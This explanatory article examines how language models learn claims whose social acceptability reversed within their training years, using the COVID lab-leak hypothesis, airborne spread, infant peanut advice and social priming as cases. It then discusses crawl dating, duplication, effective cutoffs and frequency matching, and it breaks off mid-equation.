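# How Language Models Handle Claims Whose Social Acceptability Changed During the Years of Their Training Data

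## What does it mean for a claim's acceptability to reverse within the training data?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn to produce text from an enormous collection of text that people wrote over many years. The collection includes news articles, scientific papers, forum posts and government web pages from both 2005 and 2025, and the older and newer texts often disagree. Sometimes they disagree because of new events or research findings, and sometimes because the pressure on writers changed. A claim that could damage a scientist's or journalist's reputation in one year may be safe to make a few years later, or the reverse, and this changes what people write.

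That last kind of change is an acceptability reversal, in which people become able, or stop being able, to voice a claim or take it seriously without social or professional penalty. A well-known recent example is the hypothesis that the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Prominent commentators called it a debunked conspiracy theory in 2020, and the White House has presented it as the true account since 2025. A model trained on text from before 2020 into 2025 has learned from statements of both views.

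### How a model comes to know things

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, this process lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens).

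That procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, and a document's date matters only if the date or some clue to it appears in the text. For example, the half-sentence "The theory that the coronavirus escaped from a laboratory is" might well continue with "a conspiracy theory" in an article from the spring of 2020, and might continue with "plausible, according to" in one from the spring of 2023. During pretraining, the model learns that both continuations occur and what kind of text surrounds each.

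In post-training, which comes afterwards and uses far less text, developers train the model further on instructions, examples of good answers and people's preferences between answers. This turns a text predictor into something that answers questions. It also affects how readily the model hedges, declines to answer or calls a claim false. The people who write and rate the examples have their own sense of which claims are respectable, formed in the year they did the work.

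What a model can answer from its weights alone, with no documents in front of it, is its parametric knowledge. Developers usually publish a date at which the training text ends, the reported cutoff. A model with a reported cutoff of January 2025 can know about later events only if someone puts them into the prompt, the text a user or a program gives the model to work from. (Its knowledge of a particular source may stop well before that date, at what researchers call the effective cutoff.)

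### Three changes that look alike in the text

Elizabeth II died on 8 September 2022, and Charles III became the British head of state. A web page from 2015 that names Elizabeth as the reigning monarch was correct when written but is wrong today because the world changed.

In an evidence reversal, the best available evidence comes to support a different answer, even though the facts may not have changed. Peanuts affected babies in 2000 the same way they do now, so a leaflet from that year telling parents to withhold them was already giving poor advice, although its author could not have known.

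A claim's acceptability can reverse even if the facts and the evidence stay the same. The number of documents that support the claim can jump within a few months because people who already half believed it now feel free to write. The years before the jump are the claim's stigma period, when people who believed it risked a penalty for saying so and wrote less about it, while its opponents wrote freely. Text from a stigma period therefore reflects both what people thought and what they were willing to endorse publicly.

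The difference matters when someone has to choose between an old document and a new one. In the monarch example, the newer document is the better source. In the peanut example it usually is too, because its author has seen trials that the earlier author had not. When a claim's acceptability has reversed, the newer document isn't necessarily more reliable. Its author may finally be able to speak freely, or may be under new pressure in the opposite direction, and the document's date doesn't show which.

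A claim is acceptable to an audience if that audience will give it a hearing, even if few of its members believe it. Acceptability therefore depends on the audience, and a statement that ends a career in a university department may win applause in a legislature on the same day.

### The laboratory-origin hypothesis

Doctors in Wuhan, China, reported the first cases of an unexplained pneumonia in December 2019. The cause was a new coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2. Wuhan also has a leading centre of research on bat coronaviruses, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and people began to ask almost at once whether the outbreak was connected to it.

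"Laboratory origin" covers several claims, and much of the confusion in this history comes from treating them as one. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) distinguishes an accident with a virus during field research or laboratory work from deliberate manipulation of a virus followed by a biosafety breach. Every US intelligence agency has rejected a third claim, that China built a biological weapon.

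**The stigma period.** In February 2020 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, pointed out on Fox News that a high-security laboratory stood a few miles from the Wuhan food market suspected as the source of the outbreak. GZERO Media's *Lessons from the COVID lab-leak fiasco* quotes him as saying "We don't have evidence that this disease originated there". He called a bioweapon "very unlikely". Within days, others on the right turned the question into a bioweapon story, and journalists and scientists then dismissed both versions as a "debunked conspiracy theory". The GZERO article is an opinion piece written after attitudes had changed, so its criticism of the press benefits from hindsight. Cotton's words do support its narrower point, that journalists and scientists treated a request for investigation as if it were a much wilder claim.

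On 19 February 2020, twenty-seven scientists published a statement in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, that condemned any suggestion of a non-natural origin as a conspiracy theory. On 17 March, the journal *Nature Medicine* published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", in which five virologists and evolutionary biologists argued from the genome that the virus was "not a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus". They added, more broadly, that they did not find any laboratory-based scenario plausible.

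Private views on the virus's origin were less uniform. In July 2026 Senator Rand Paul released notes that Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had kept during the pandemic. NPR's *Rand Paul releases Anthony Fauci's pandemic-era diary notes* (2026) reports that the entry for 1 February 2020 lists a dozen researchers on a conference call about whether a key part of the genome could have evolved naturally. By Fauci's account, only two of them argued for a natural origin. Paul takes the notes as proof that what Fauci told the country differed from what he wrote. The virologist Felicia Goodrum suggested to NPR instead that Fauci may have been less certain among colleagues than in front of a frightened public. The notes also don't all support the same explanation. In an entry from 26 January, Fauci wrote that the market was not the source, and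 then that "somewhere the virus jumped from animals to humans".

Some government scientists also took the possibility seriously. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* describes a 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, that was not public until June 2026. U.S. Right to Know campaigns on this subject, but the document's existence matters more here than the group's opinion of it. A model trained on the public text of 2020 learned from the paper, the statement and the newspaper columns, but not from the call or the assessment. The call became public knowledge in June 2021, when news organizations obtained Fauci's emails through freedom-of-information requests. Fauci's own notes on the call were not public until 2026.

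On 8 February 2021, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of falsehoods it would remove. It dropped the claim from the list on 26 May 2021. The rule lasted less than four months and, as written, did not cover claims that a natural virus had escaped by accident, so GZERO Media's statement that believers in a lab leak would have been banned from social media is too sweeping. The rule may still have silenced people it did not cover, since a user who wanted to mention an accident could not be sure how a moderator would read the post.

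That March, a joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts had judged a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". On 14 May, eighteen scientists published a letter in *Science* asking for a proper investigation of both hypotheses, and on 26 May, the same day as Facebook's change, President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to report within ninety days. The one new factual claim was a newspaper report that three staff of the Wuhan institute had sought hospital care in November 2019. The agencies later concluded that this supported neither hypothesis, because the symptoms fitted many illnesses. Hardly any new virology had appeared, but different people were now asking about a laboratory origin, and the penalty for asking disappeared within about two weeks.

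US intelligence agencies attach a level of confidence to their judgements. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or poorly corroborated, and moderate confidence means that it is credible but not firm. In the 2021 assessment of COVID-19's origins, as WHO's advisory group summarizes it, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an infected animal with low confidence, the FBI favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three agencies were undecided. In February 2023 the press reported that the Department of Energy had moved from undecided to a laboratory origin, with low confidence. By GZERO Media's count, five bodies then favoured natural exposure and two favoured a laboratory origin. The CIA also moved from undecided to a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence.

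The public heard that three agencies had concluded that the virus came from a laboratory, but two of them had done so at the lowest level of confidence. The 2023 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, found no direct evidence of a biosafety incident, nor of the virus in any Wuhan laboratory before the pandemic. None of the agencies has given WHO the data behind its judgement.

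Many virologists hold that the scientific evidence meanwhile moved the other way. In July 2022 two studies in *Science*, one led by Michael Worobey and one by Jonathan Pekar, reported that the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan Seafood Market, including cases with no known link to it, and that two lineages of the virus had probably crossed into humans separately. Goodrum made much the same argument to NPR in 2026, saying that both lineages and susceptible animals were at the market and that none of the initial cases map to the Wuhan institute. According to NPR, a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, found that most scientists in the field shared this view.

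The Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a panel of independent experts that WHO set up in 2021, published the most thorough official review of COVID-19's origin on 27 June 2025. It examined four hypotheses and called an animal origin the "best supported hypothesis", although the closest known bat viruses are too distantly related to be the direct source, and the virus might have spread at the Wuhan market after first crossing to humans elsewhere. The group could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident. It found no new support for import on frozen food, and no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural mutation and recombination.

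The panel reached that last verdict because WHO had asked China for the health records of laboratory staff and for documents on biosafety in Wuhan, and China had not supplied them. These missing records are central to the dispute, because the evidence that could support an animal origin is partly public, while the evidence that could support an accident, if any exists, is mostly in files that outsiders have never seen. "Best supported by the available data" is therefore accurate but weaker than it sounds. In its news release on the study, WHO (2025) quoted its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as saying that "all hypotheses must remain on the table". Four members of the panel declined to put their names to the assessment, and one of them resigned. *COVID's origins*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by 23 of the 27 original members, restated the position that most peer-reviewed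 evidence supports an animal origin, but that there is no certainty about when, where or how it happened.

Some virologists consider even that framing too generous to the other side. *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (The Conversation, 2025), by scientists who also wrote the 2020 *Nature Medicine* paper, blames "false balance" in reporting for keeping conspiracy theories alive. In their account, the press was too dismissive in 2020 and then overcorrected by becoming too respectful, while the evidence moved towards the press's original answer.

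Weissman (2026) makes a serious quantitative case for the other side in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*. He starts with the odds of each origin as of 2019, before any evidence from the outbreak, and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. This family of viruses had caused one known natural epidemic in humans, SARS in 2003, in roughly twenty years, so he sets the yearly chance of another at 1/20. For a laboratory origin, he considers only the kind of research described in DEFUSE, a rejected 2018 grant proposal that involved the Wuhan institute and would have built hybrid coronaviruses. He puts the chance that such work went ahead anyway at 0.8, the chance that it made an especially transmissible virus at 0.1, and the chance of a leak in a given year at 0.1 or more. He rounds the product to about 1/140 (it is nearer 1/125), which makes the starting odds 7 to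 1 against a laboratory origin.

Weissman puts the probability that the outbreak would begin in Wuhan at 0.8 if DEFUSE-type work caused it, and at 1/100, the city's approximate share of the region's urban population, if its origin was natural. Multiplying the ratio of these, 80, by the odds of 1/7 before location is considered gives about 11 to 1 in favour of the laboratory. He lowers this to 5 to 1 to allow for disagreement over the starting odds. The failure to find an infected host animal multiplies the odds by at least 3.5. When he also includes early evolution and two features of the genome, the odds "strongly favor research".

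This method lets a reader see where to object. The 1/100 contributes most to the result, and someone who thinks that the wildlife trade or the search for cases made Wuhan likelier than its population suggests will replace it with a larger number. Weissman admits that two of the three laboratory figures are crude. His list of important observations leaves out the clustering of cases around the market, which is the evidence the virologists rely on most. Robert Garry, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, raised a different objection, telling NPR that no laboratory is known to have held a virus close enough to SARS-CoV-2 to make it from. Weissman also notes that published calculations of this type vary widely, mostly because of a few extreme factors.

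The change in acceptability in May 2021 did not follow the evidence, whether the virologists or Weissman is right. If the virologists are right, evidence and acceptability moved in opposite directions after 2021. The largest single number in Weissman's calculation is based on where the outbreak began, which everybody knew in January 2020, just before the claim became hardest to voice.

As of 2026, the reversal on the lab-leak claim is complete in the US government. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes how the Trump administration took down some official pages of COVID-19 information in 2025 and put up The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), whose full title includes "The True Origins of Covid-19". On 18 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing Director of National Intelligence, released a batch of documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. A notice in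 ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) describes the Wuhan research as "now widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak", which cites the claim's popularity instead of evidence for it. Even U.S. Right to Know, which had fought in court for records of this kind, judged that the press release went further than the documents appear to show.

The other side is now under pressure too. On 18 November 2026 Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, sent *Nature Medicine* a letter asking it to investigate alleged ghostwriting of the 2020 paper and consider retracting it, and demanding details within 30 days. *The NIH's bluff must be called over its ghostwriting probe demand* (Sanders, 2026) argues that the letter contains no evidence for its allegations and that the journal should refuse. Sanders and Bhattacharya are both plainly partisans. But who drafted a paper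 in 2020 has no bearing on where a virus came from in 2019, and a journal facing such a demand may publish differently. Anyone who collects text from 2026 as a sample of free opinion will have to allow for this pressure, just as with text from 2020.

The lab-leak claim became the official position in one community but remains a minority view among virologists, most of whom still favor an animal origin. A model's training data includes text from both communities. How a model should answer a user who asks about the origin is a separate question.

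### Airborne spread of COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 WHO posted on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and asked readers to help stop misinformation. It held that the virus travelled mainly on contaminated surfaces and in droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two. If that was right, distance and hand-washing were the main defences, but ventilation and good masks mattered much more if people were breathing in fine particles that hang in a room for hours.

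Evidence against the official view came early. After a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March 2020, 53 of the 61 people present fell ill, which is hard to explain by droplets alone. On 6 July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognize airborne transmission. Three days later WHO conceded that it could not rule out such spread in crowded indoor spaces. On 30 April 2021 WHO began describing inhaling airborne particles as a route of infection in its public guidance, and in December 2021 it used the word "airborne" there without qualification. In April 2024 it published new terminology for all diseases that spread through the air.

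Evidence and acceptability moved in the same direction here, though acceptability changed some months later. Aerosol researchers have described how infectious-disease specialists dismissed them in the first half of 2020. The penalty was short and fairly mild, and specialists debated the claim openly in journals throughout. A model that simply preferred later text would reach the better-supported answer. It could still get a narrower point wrong, because many confident pages about droplets and surfaces date from the spring of 2020, when people were writing about the virus more than about almost anything else.

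### Peanuts in infancy

In 1998 the British government advised families with a history of allergy not to give their children peanuts before the age of three, and in 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for infants at high risk. The advice rested on the plausible idea that a child who was never exposed to peanuts could not become sensitive to them. Peanut allergy kept rising, and in 2008 the American academy withdrew its advice for lack of evidence. The same year, Gideon Du Toit and colleagues reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Jewish children in Israel, where babies eat peanut snacks from an early age.

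The LEAP trial (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy), which Du Toit and colleagues published on 23 February 2015, reversed the advice. They randomly assigned 640 infants between four and eleven months old with severe eczema, egg allergy or both either to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until the age of five. Among children whose skin test had shown no sensitivity at the start, 13.7 per cent of those who avoided peanut became allergic, compared with 1.9 per cent of those who ate it. Among children who already showed slight sensitivity, the figures were 35.3 and 10.6 per cent. In January 2017, US guidelines began to recommend peanut from as early as four to six months for infants at the highest risk.

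Almost nobody suffered for holding either view. A paediatrician who doubted the old advice in 2005 could publish those doubts, and one who had given it in good faith in 2001 needed only to stop giving it. The amount of text supporting each view in a given period therefore fairly reflects what experts believed at the time. The reversal also came in two steps, so pages written between 2008 and 2015 often make no specific recommendation.

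Most experiments on how language models handle outdated claims use reversals like this one, or changes in the world like the new king, because the correct answers are known. These experiments can show whether a model picks up the later of two conflicting statements, but not what happens when a penalty for expressing one view made it less common in the earlier text, because the claims they use carried no such penalty. Their results apply fairly well to the airborne case but only partly to the laboratory-origin case.

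### Social priming

The last case went the other way, from respectable to doubtful. Social priming is the idea that a slight cue can change how people behave without their noticing its influence. In the most famous study, from 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows had students unscramble sentences. Students whose sentences contained words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", then walked more slowly down the corridor. Textbooks included the result. In his 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman wrote that disbelief in such findings was "not an option".

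In January 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking study with 120 participants, using infrared sensors instead of a person with a stopwatch, and found no effect. In a second experiment they led some of the experimenters to expect slow walking, and the effect reappeared, which suggested that experimenters' expectations had contributed to the original result. That September Kahneman wrote to researchers in the field, warning of a "train wreck". Larger replications of other priming studies also failed over the following years, and in 2017 he publicly conceded that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants.

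The claim became less acceptable as the evidence for it weakened. A psychologist who cites the walking study today without a caveat risks looking careless, whereas before 2012 it was more risky to doubt it. Some doubters complained of hostility from established researchers, so the early text probably understates doubt. Opinion also turned against more than the replications had tested. Word priming, in which people recognize "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", is a solid finding that shares the name, and a model trained on text that is scornful of "priming" in general could easily dismiss it too.

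This reversal has no clear date. Bargh and others have defended parts of the work, popular books from before 2012 are still on sale, and websites still repeat the walking study as fact. The later text is a mixture of work by researchers who changed their minds and writers who never heard that the findings had been questioned.

| Case | The world | The evidence | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory origin of COVID-19 | No change: the origin is a fixed past event | Disputed. Many virologists see a move towards an animal origin from 2022; SAGO (2025) finds that origin best supported and an accident impossible to assess; Weissman disagrees | Low from February 2020; rose sharply in May 2021; official US position since 2025; still a minority view among virologists |
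| Airborne spread of COVID-19 | No change relevant to the question | Moved towards airborne spread, 2020–2021 | Rose in the same direction, some months behind; WHO's guidance changed in April and December 2021 |
| Peanut avoidance in infancy | No change relevant to the question | Weakened by 2008; reversed by the LEAP trial in February 2015 | Little penalty on either side at any time |
| Social priming | No change | Moved against the best-known effects from January 2012 | High until about 2012, then fell over several years |

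## How much text from each period does a model learn from?

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the web, and the largest public store of web pages is Common Crawl. Since 2007, the non-profit behind it has used a program called a crawler to visit web addresses and save their contents. The non-profit now publishes a crawl of two to three billion pages roughly every month. Developers combine many of these crawls, filter out spam and menus, remove repeated passages and train on the rest.

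A corpus built this way up to the end of 2025 contains text from many earlier years. Each year's share depends on how long its pages stayed online, how often the crawler revisited them and how many copies exist. Those shares can skew what a model learns about a claim such as the laboratory origin of COVID-19, which people wrote about differently in 2020 than in 2023.

### When did someone write this page?

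A crawl records the day it fetched a page, which may be years after someone wrote it. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, looked for a better date in the "Last-Modified" header that a web server can send with a page. Only about 17 per cent of pages had one. In a crawl from autumn 2023, most of those dates fell on the days of the crawl itself, probably because many servers now generate pages on request.

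Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, dated pages in C4, a widely used corpus made from the crawl of April 2019. They picked a million of its addresses at random and looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, had first stored each one. They estimated that 92 per cent of the pages were from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of pages that were ten to twenty years old when crawled. The Archive had a record of only about 65 per cent of the addresses. It also sometimes first stores a page many months after it goes up, so the pages are probably somewhat older than estimated. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, found that several other well-known corpora also record when a document was collected but not when it was created.

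Researchers who need text from a particular year therefore tend to settle for the crawl date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes vintage models, which learn only from text that existed before a chosen date. The paper sorts FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of quality-filtered web pages, by crawl date into twelve yearly sets of about 100 billion tokens each, from 2013 to 2024. This keeps text from 2022 out of the 2020 set, as vintage models require, but the set can still include text from 2012.

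*TiMoE* (2025) gives the same warning about a 100-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu, which it divides into six consecutive periods by crawl date. From oldest to newest, the periods contain 8.7, 15.7, 24.8, 21.3, 19.6 and 9.8 billion tokens. The last period, which runs into 2024, supplies about a tenth of the text, and some of that is older writing that the crawler fetched late.

### Old pages get more chances

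If Common Crawl made exactly one crawl a month and never missed a page, a page that went up in January 2020 and stayed up would appear in 72 crawls by the end of 2025, while a page from January 2025 would appear in only 12. Unless developers remove the repeats, the older page counts six times as much as the newer one.

Real crawls are patchier than that. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them from addresses the crawler had never visited before. About two thirds were return visits, but an old address can hold new text, as a newspaper's front page does every morning. Crawls made years apart share few pages. Thompson gives the overlap between a 2019 crawl and a 2023 crawl as less than 0.4 per cent of pages.

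Whole websites persist across crawls more than single pages do. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, compared Common Crawl's crawls from 2020 to 2025 with a statistical model in which some sites appear every time and the rest come and go. The best fit put about 40 per cent of sites in the permanent group, which consists of sites that many others link to. Because the crawler never misses them, they make up a larger share of any one crawl than of the web it draws on. This matters for stigmatized claims, although the study did not look at any. Newspapers, universities and health agencies are the sort of well-linked sites that a crawler keeps revisiting, and in 2020 they mostly published the dismissal of the laboratory hypothesis. The crawler may have visited a small blog where someone argued for it once or not at all.

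Developers try to undo the repetition by deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical text, but their methods differ. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, assembled 114 crawls from May 2013 to July 2024 and removed duplicates only within each month, because they worried that comparing months with one another would discard updated pages in which a few key facts had changed but most of the wording had not. A page that stayed up for years can therefore occur many times in their corpus. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, deduplicated the open corpus RedPajama-V2 from the newest crawl back to the oldest, so the older crawls keep fewer unique documents. An old article that is still online then counts once. The advantage of old pages thus depends partly on developers' choices, which the companies that build the leading models seldom publish.

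### Finding the effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, worked out how to tell from a finished model which period's version of a text it had learned best. They used perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) ).

The quantity in the brackets is the same average that pretraining lowers. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, and one that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. A passage that appeared many times in the training data usually has a low perplexity.

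The procedure has five steps.

1. Take 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and save each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the scores and average the rest. This removes oddities such as a page that briefly became a redirect.
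4. Rescale the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, since raw perplexities from differently trained models are not comparable.
5. Find the month with the lowest average. This is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Since the articles are the same in every month, a dip in the curve can't come from easier topics. The dip is often broad, so Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a range of dates around the lowest point. To check the result against the training data, they indexed nearly four trillion tokens of open corpora, searched for text resembling each article, and matched each hit to the closest monthly version.

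Three families of models had learned from the Pile, an open corpus whose makers deliberately included three copies of the complete Wikipedia from March 2020. All three families had a sharp minimum in that month. Cheng and colleagues then looked at a version of one of these models, Pythia, trained on a deduplicated copy of the corpus. The sharp minimum disappeared, and the effective cutoff moved earlier. This is the study's most direct evidence that the number of copies decides which version a model predicts best.

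Later models had much larger gaps. The RedPajama model's training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model fitted the mid-2019 versions of articles best. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions older than 2023. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but their model still fitted the versions from around January 2020 best, because its training data included copies of the articles from other websites.

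Cheng and colleagues identify two causes. First, deduplication misses many duplicates. They found two copies of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers, and ten identical copies of the one on the actor Adam Sandler. Second, new crawls contain old text. A crawl from 2023 includes Wikipedia versions going back to 2016. A version from 2019 has had years to spread to other sites, while the newest version has usually had no time to do so.

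The gap has not closed since. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the procedure on newer models and compared it with a different test. In that test, they gave each model the words "In 2015 there", "In 2016 there" and so on, and noted the first year after which a present or future verb became more probable than "was" or "were".

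| Model | End of training data | Wikipedia version that fits best | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |

Across thirteen models, the verb test missed the true end of the data by ten months on average, and the Wikipedia test by 2.7 years. The models had clearly learned enough from the last years' text to tell which years were over, but there was too little of it to displace the older wording of encyclopedia articles. OLMo 2 models that had only been pretrained also gave outdated facts. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked them for the latest instance of something that recurs, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics, the models gave the current answer 4 per cent of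 the time and an outdated one 81 per cent.

These results apply in part to stigmatized claims. Extra copies give a text more weight whatever it says, so the mechanism should work on an April 2020 article ridiculing the laboratory hypothesis just as it does on an old biography of an actor. The effect may differ in size, because few pages are copied as often as Wikipedia's. Testing this would require a large set of pages about claims whose acceptability had reversed, not just the Wikipedia article about COVID-19's origin, because Cheng and colleagues found that their curves became unreliable with only 50 articles.

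### Declared, detected and self-reported cutoffs

Measuring perplexity requires a model's token probabilities, which companies often don't release. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses only the model's answers to questions. The researchers had the language model DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. They checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 questions, about seven for each week, whose answers nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct ones, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. An algorithm then searched the scores, in order of event date, for sudden drops.

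Three cutoff dates are available for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to Pęzik and colleagues, OpenAI declares a cutoff of July 2024. Their test detected the cutoff ten months earlier, in September 2023, when the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19. When asked, the model itself answered September 2021. WHO introduced its new terminology for airborne diseases in April 2024, between the detected and declared dates. A user who relied on the declared date would expect the model to have learned the new terms, but it might well not have.

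Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the self-reported date reflects cautious post-training or a mismatch between the model's description of itself and its training data. Another possible reason is that people and chatbots have kept repeating September 2021 online because it was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. If so, this is a small example of repetition giving an old statement more weight than newer ones.

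Not every model shows such a gap. xAI's Grok-4 scored 1.67 on average until November 2024, its declared cutoff. Other models' scores fall in stages. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues read this as a sign of separate training phases. That may be right for some models, but 13 of the 35 they tested, from nine developers, have a drop in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies finished a training phase in the same month. A source of text that they all used, or questions that became harder from that month on, would produce the same pattern.

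Declared cutoff dates can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a declared cutoff may cover only pretraining, while people's ratings of answers, which developers collect later, add information from up to a few months after that date.

This kind of test shows whether a model has learned about an event, but not how much of its training text came from each side of a disagreement. A model could correctly answer every question about the events of 2023, including the Department of Energy's change of view on the COVID-19 lab-leak hypothesis, and still have been trained on ten dismissals from 2020 for each later article that took the idea seriously.

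### Posts that disappear

Recrawling and copying affect text on any subject. When a claim's acceptability has reversed, people also remove text because of what it says. Moderators delete posts, platforms close accounts, and authors take down what has become embarrassing. These removals leave even less text on a subject that some people had already avoided writing about for fear of a penalty.

How much deleted text reaches a model depends on when it was deleted. A crawler can save a forum post only while it is online. If a moderator deletes the post within an hour, it will almost never enter a corpus. If its author deletes it two years later, older crawls may still contain it, but a developer who uses only the latest crawl won't train on it. Corpora that combine many years of crawls are therefore a better record of deleted opinion than corpora built from a single year's, though they also contain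 more outdated copies.

Facebook's four-month ban on calling the virus man-made probably removed little text from web corpora directly, since most Facebook posts are behind a login and Common Crawl doesn't collect them. The ban may have had more effect by reducing how often people shared links, because some training sets have selected pages by their popularity on social media. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 (2019) from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, and the Pile includes a later collection that follows the same rule. Under that rule, a page defending a disreputable claim was included only if a post linking to it got enough votes from Reddit users, who might have found the claim disreputable themselves.

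Official statements of an earlier view can also be removed. The Trump administration took down official COVID-19 pages in 2025, which left fewer pages stating the earlier government position for later crawls to collect. Text from crawls before 2025 still contains those pages, so a corpus may include many statements of a view that has vanished from the live web.

### Later articles that repeat the old view

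An article about a change of opinion usually has to state the old opinion. GZERO Media's criticism of the press, written after attitudes had shifted, repeats the phrase "debunked conspiracy theory" to condemn it. News stories from 2026 about Fauci's notes explain what scientists had told the public in 2020. Each such article is another recent document that puts the laboratory hypothesis near the words "conspiracy theory". Pretraining on these articles makes a model more likely to produce those words near mentions of the hypothesis, although it can also learn from phrases such as "critics called it" and "the press wrongly dismissed it as" to distinguish reporting the label from endorsing it.

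For the laboratory hypothesis, retelling and the advantage of old pages both add to the text that contains the dismissal. The effect is reversed for social priming, because old copies preserve the praise of the walking study, and later articles that criticize the study repeat its original finding.

Retelling also makes simple counts hard to interpret. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often the phrase "In [year]" occurs for each year in samples of OLMo 2's pretraining text. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first and larger stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, although the data ran to 2023. This may be partly because many of the pages are old. But people writing in 2020 also said a lot about 2008, the year of the financial crisis, and the count doesn't show whether a mention comes from an old page or a recent one.

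A count of how often "lab leak" appears next to "conspiracy theory" would have the same weakness. An informative count would need an estimate of when each document was written and a label for whether its author calls the lab leak a conspiracy theory, disputes that description or only reports it. Estimating the date is easier when documents carry a publication date, as in a count of medical reviews by year in OLMo's data. Labelling requires a human reader or another language model, and that model may itself have learned from the skewed text.

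Some of the retelling now comes from language models. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used software to detect machine-written text in 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls, and corrected for the software's errors. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. It ranges from 11.6 per cent on the best-connected sites to 27.5 per cent on the least connected.

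Visokay and colleagues measured how much of this text there is, but not which views it contains. If the models that wrote it lean towards the wording of 2019 or 2020, as the Wikipedia results suggest some do, the next models will learn some older opinions from recently dated pages.

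## When documents contradict each other, which version does training favour?

Pretraining lowers cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. When the same words have different continuations in different documents, cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its share of the cases. A model that cannot tell the documents apart should therefore reproduce the proportions in its training text, which is called frequency matching. Trained models do this roughly, and some of their departures from it matter for claims that went through a stigma period.

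### A worked example

Suppose a corpus contains 1,200 documents that discuss a claim, and each has a sentence calling the claim either plausible or baseless. Of these documents, 900 date from the claim's stigma period and 300 from afterwards.

| Period | Documents | Call the claim plausible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Late | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Both | 1,200 | 300 | 25% |

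If nothing in the text gives away a document's date, the model has to use the same probability, q, for "plausible" everywhere. Its average loss is

−0.25 log q − 0.75 log(1 − q),

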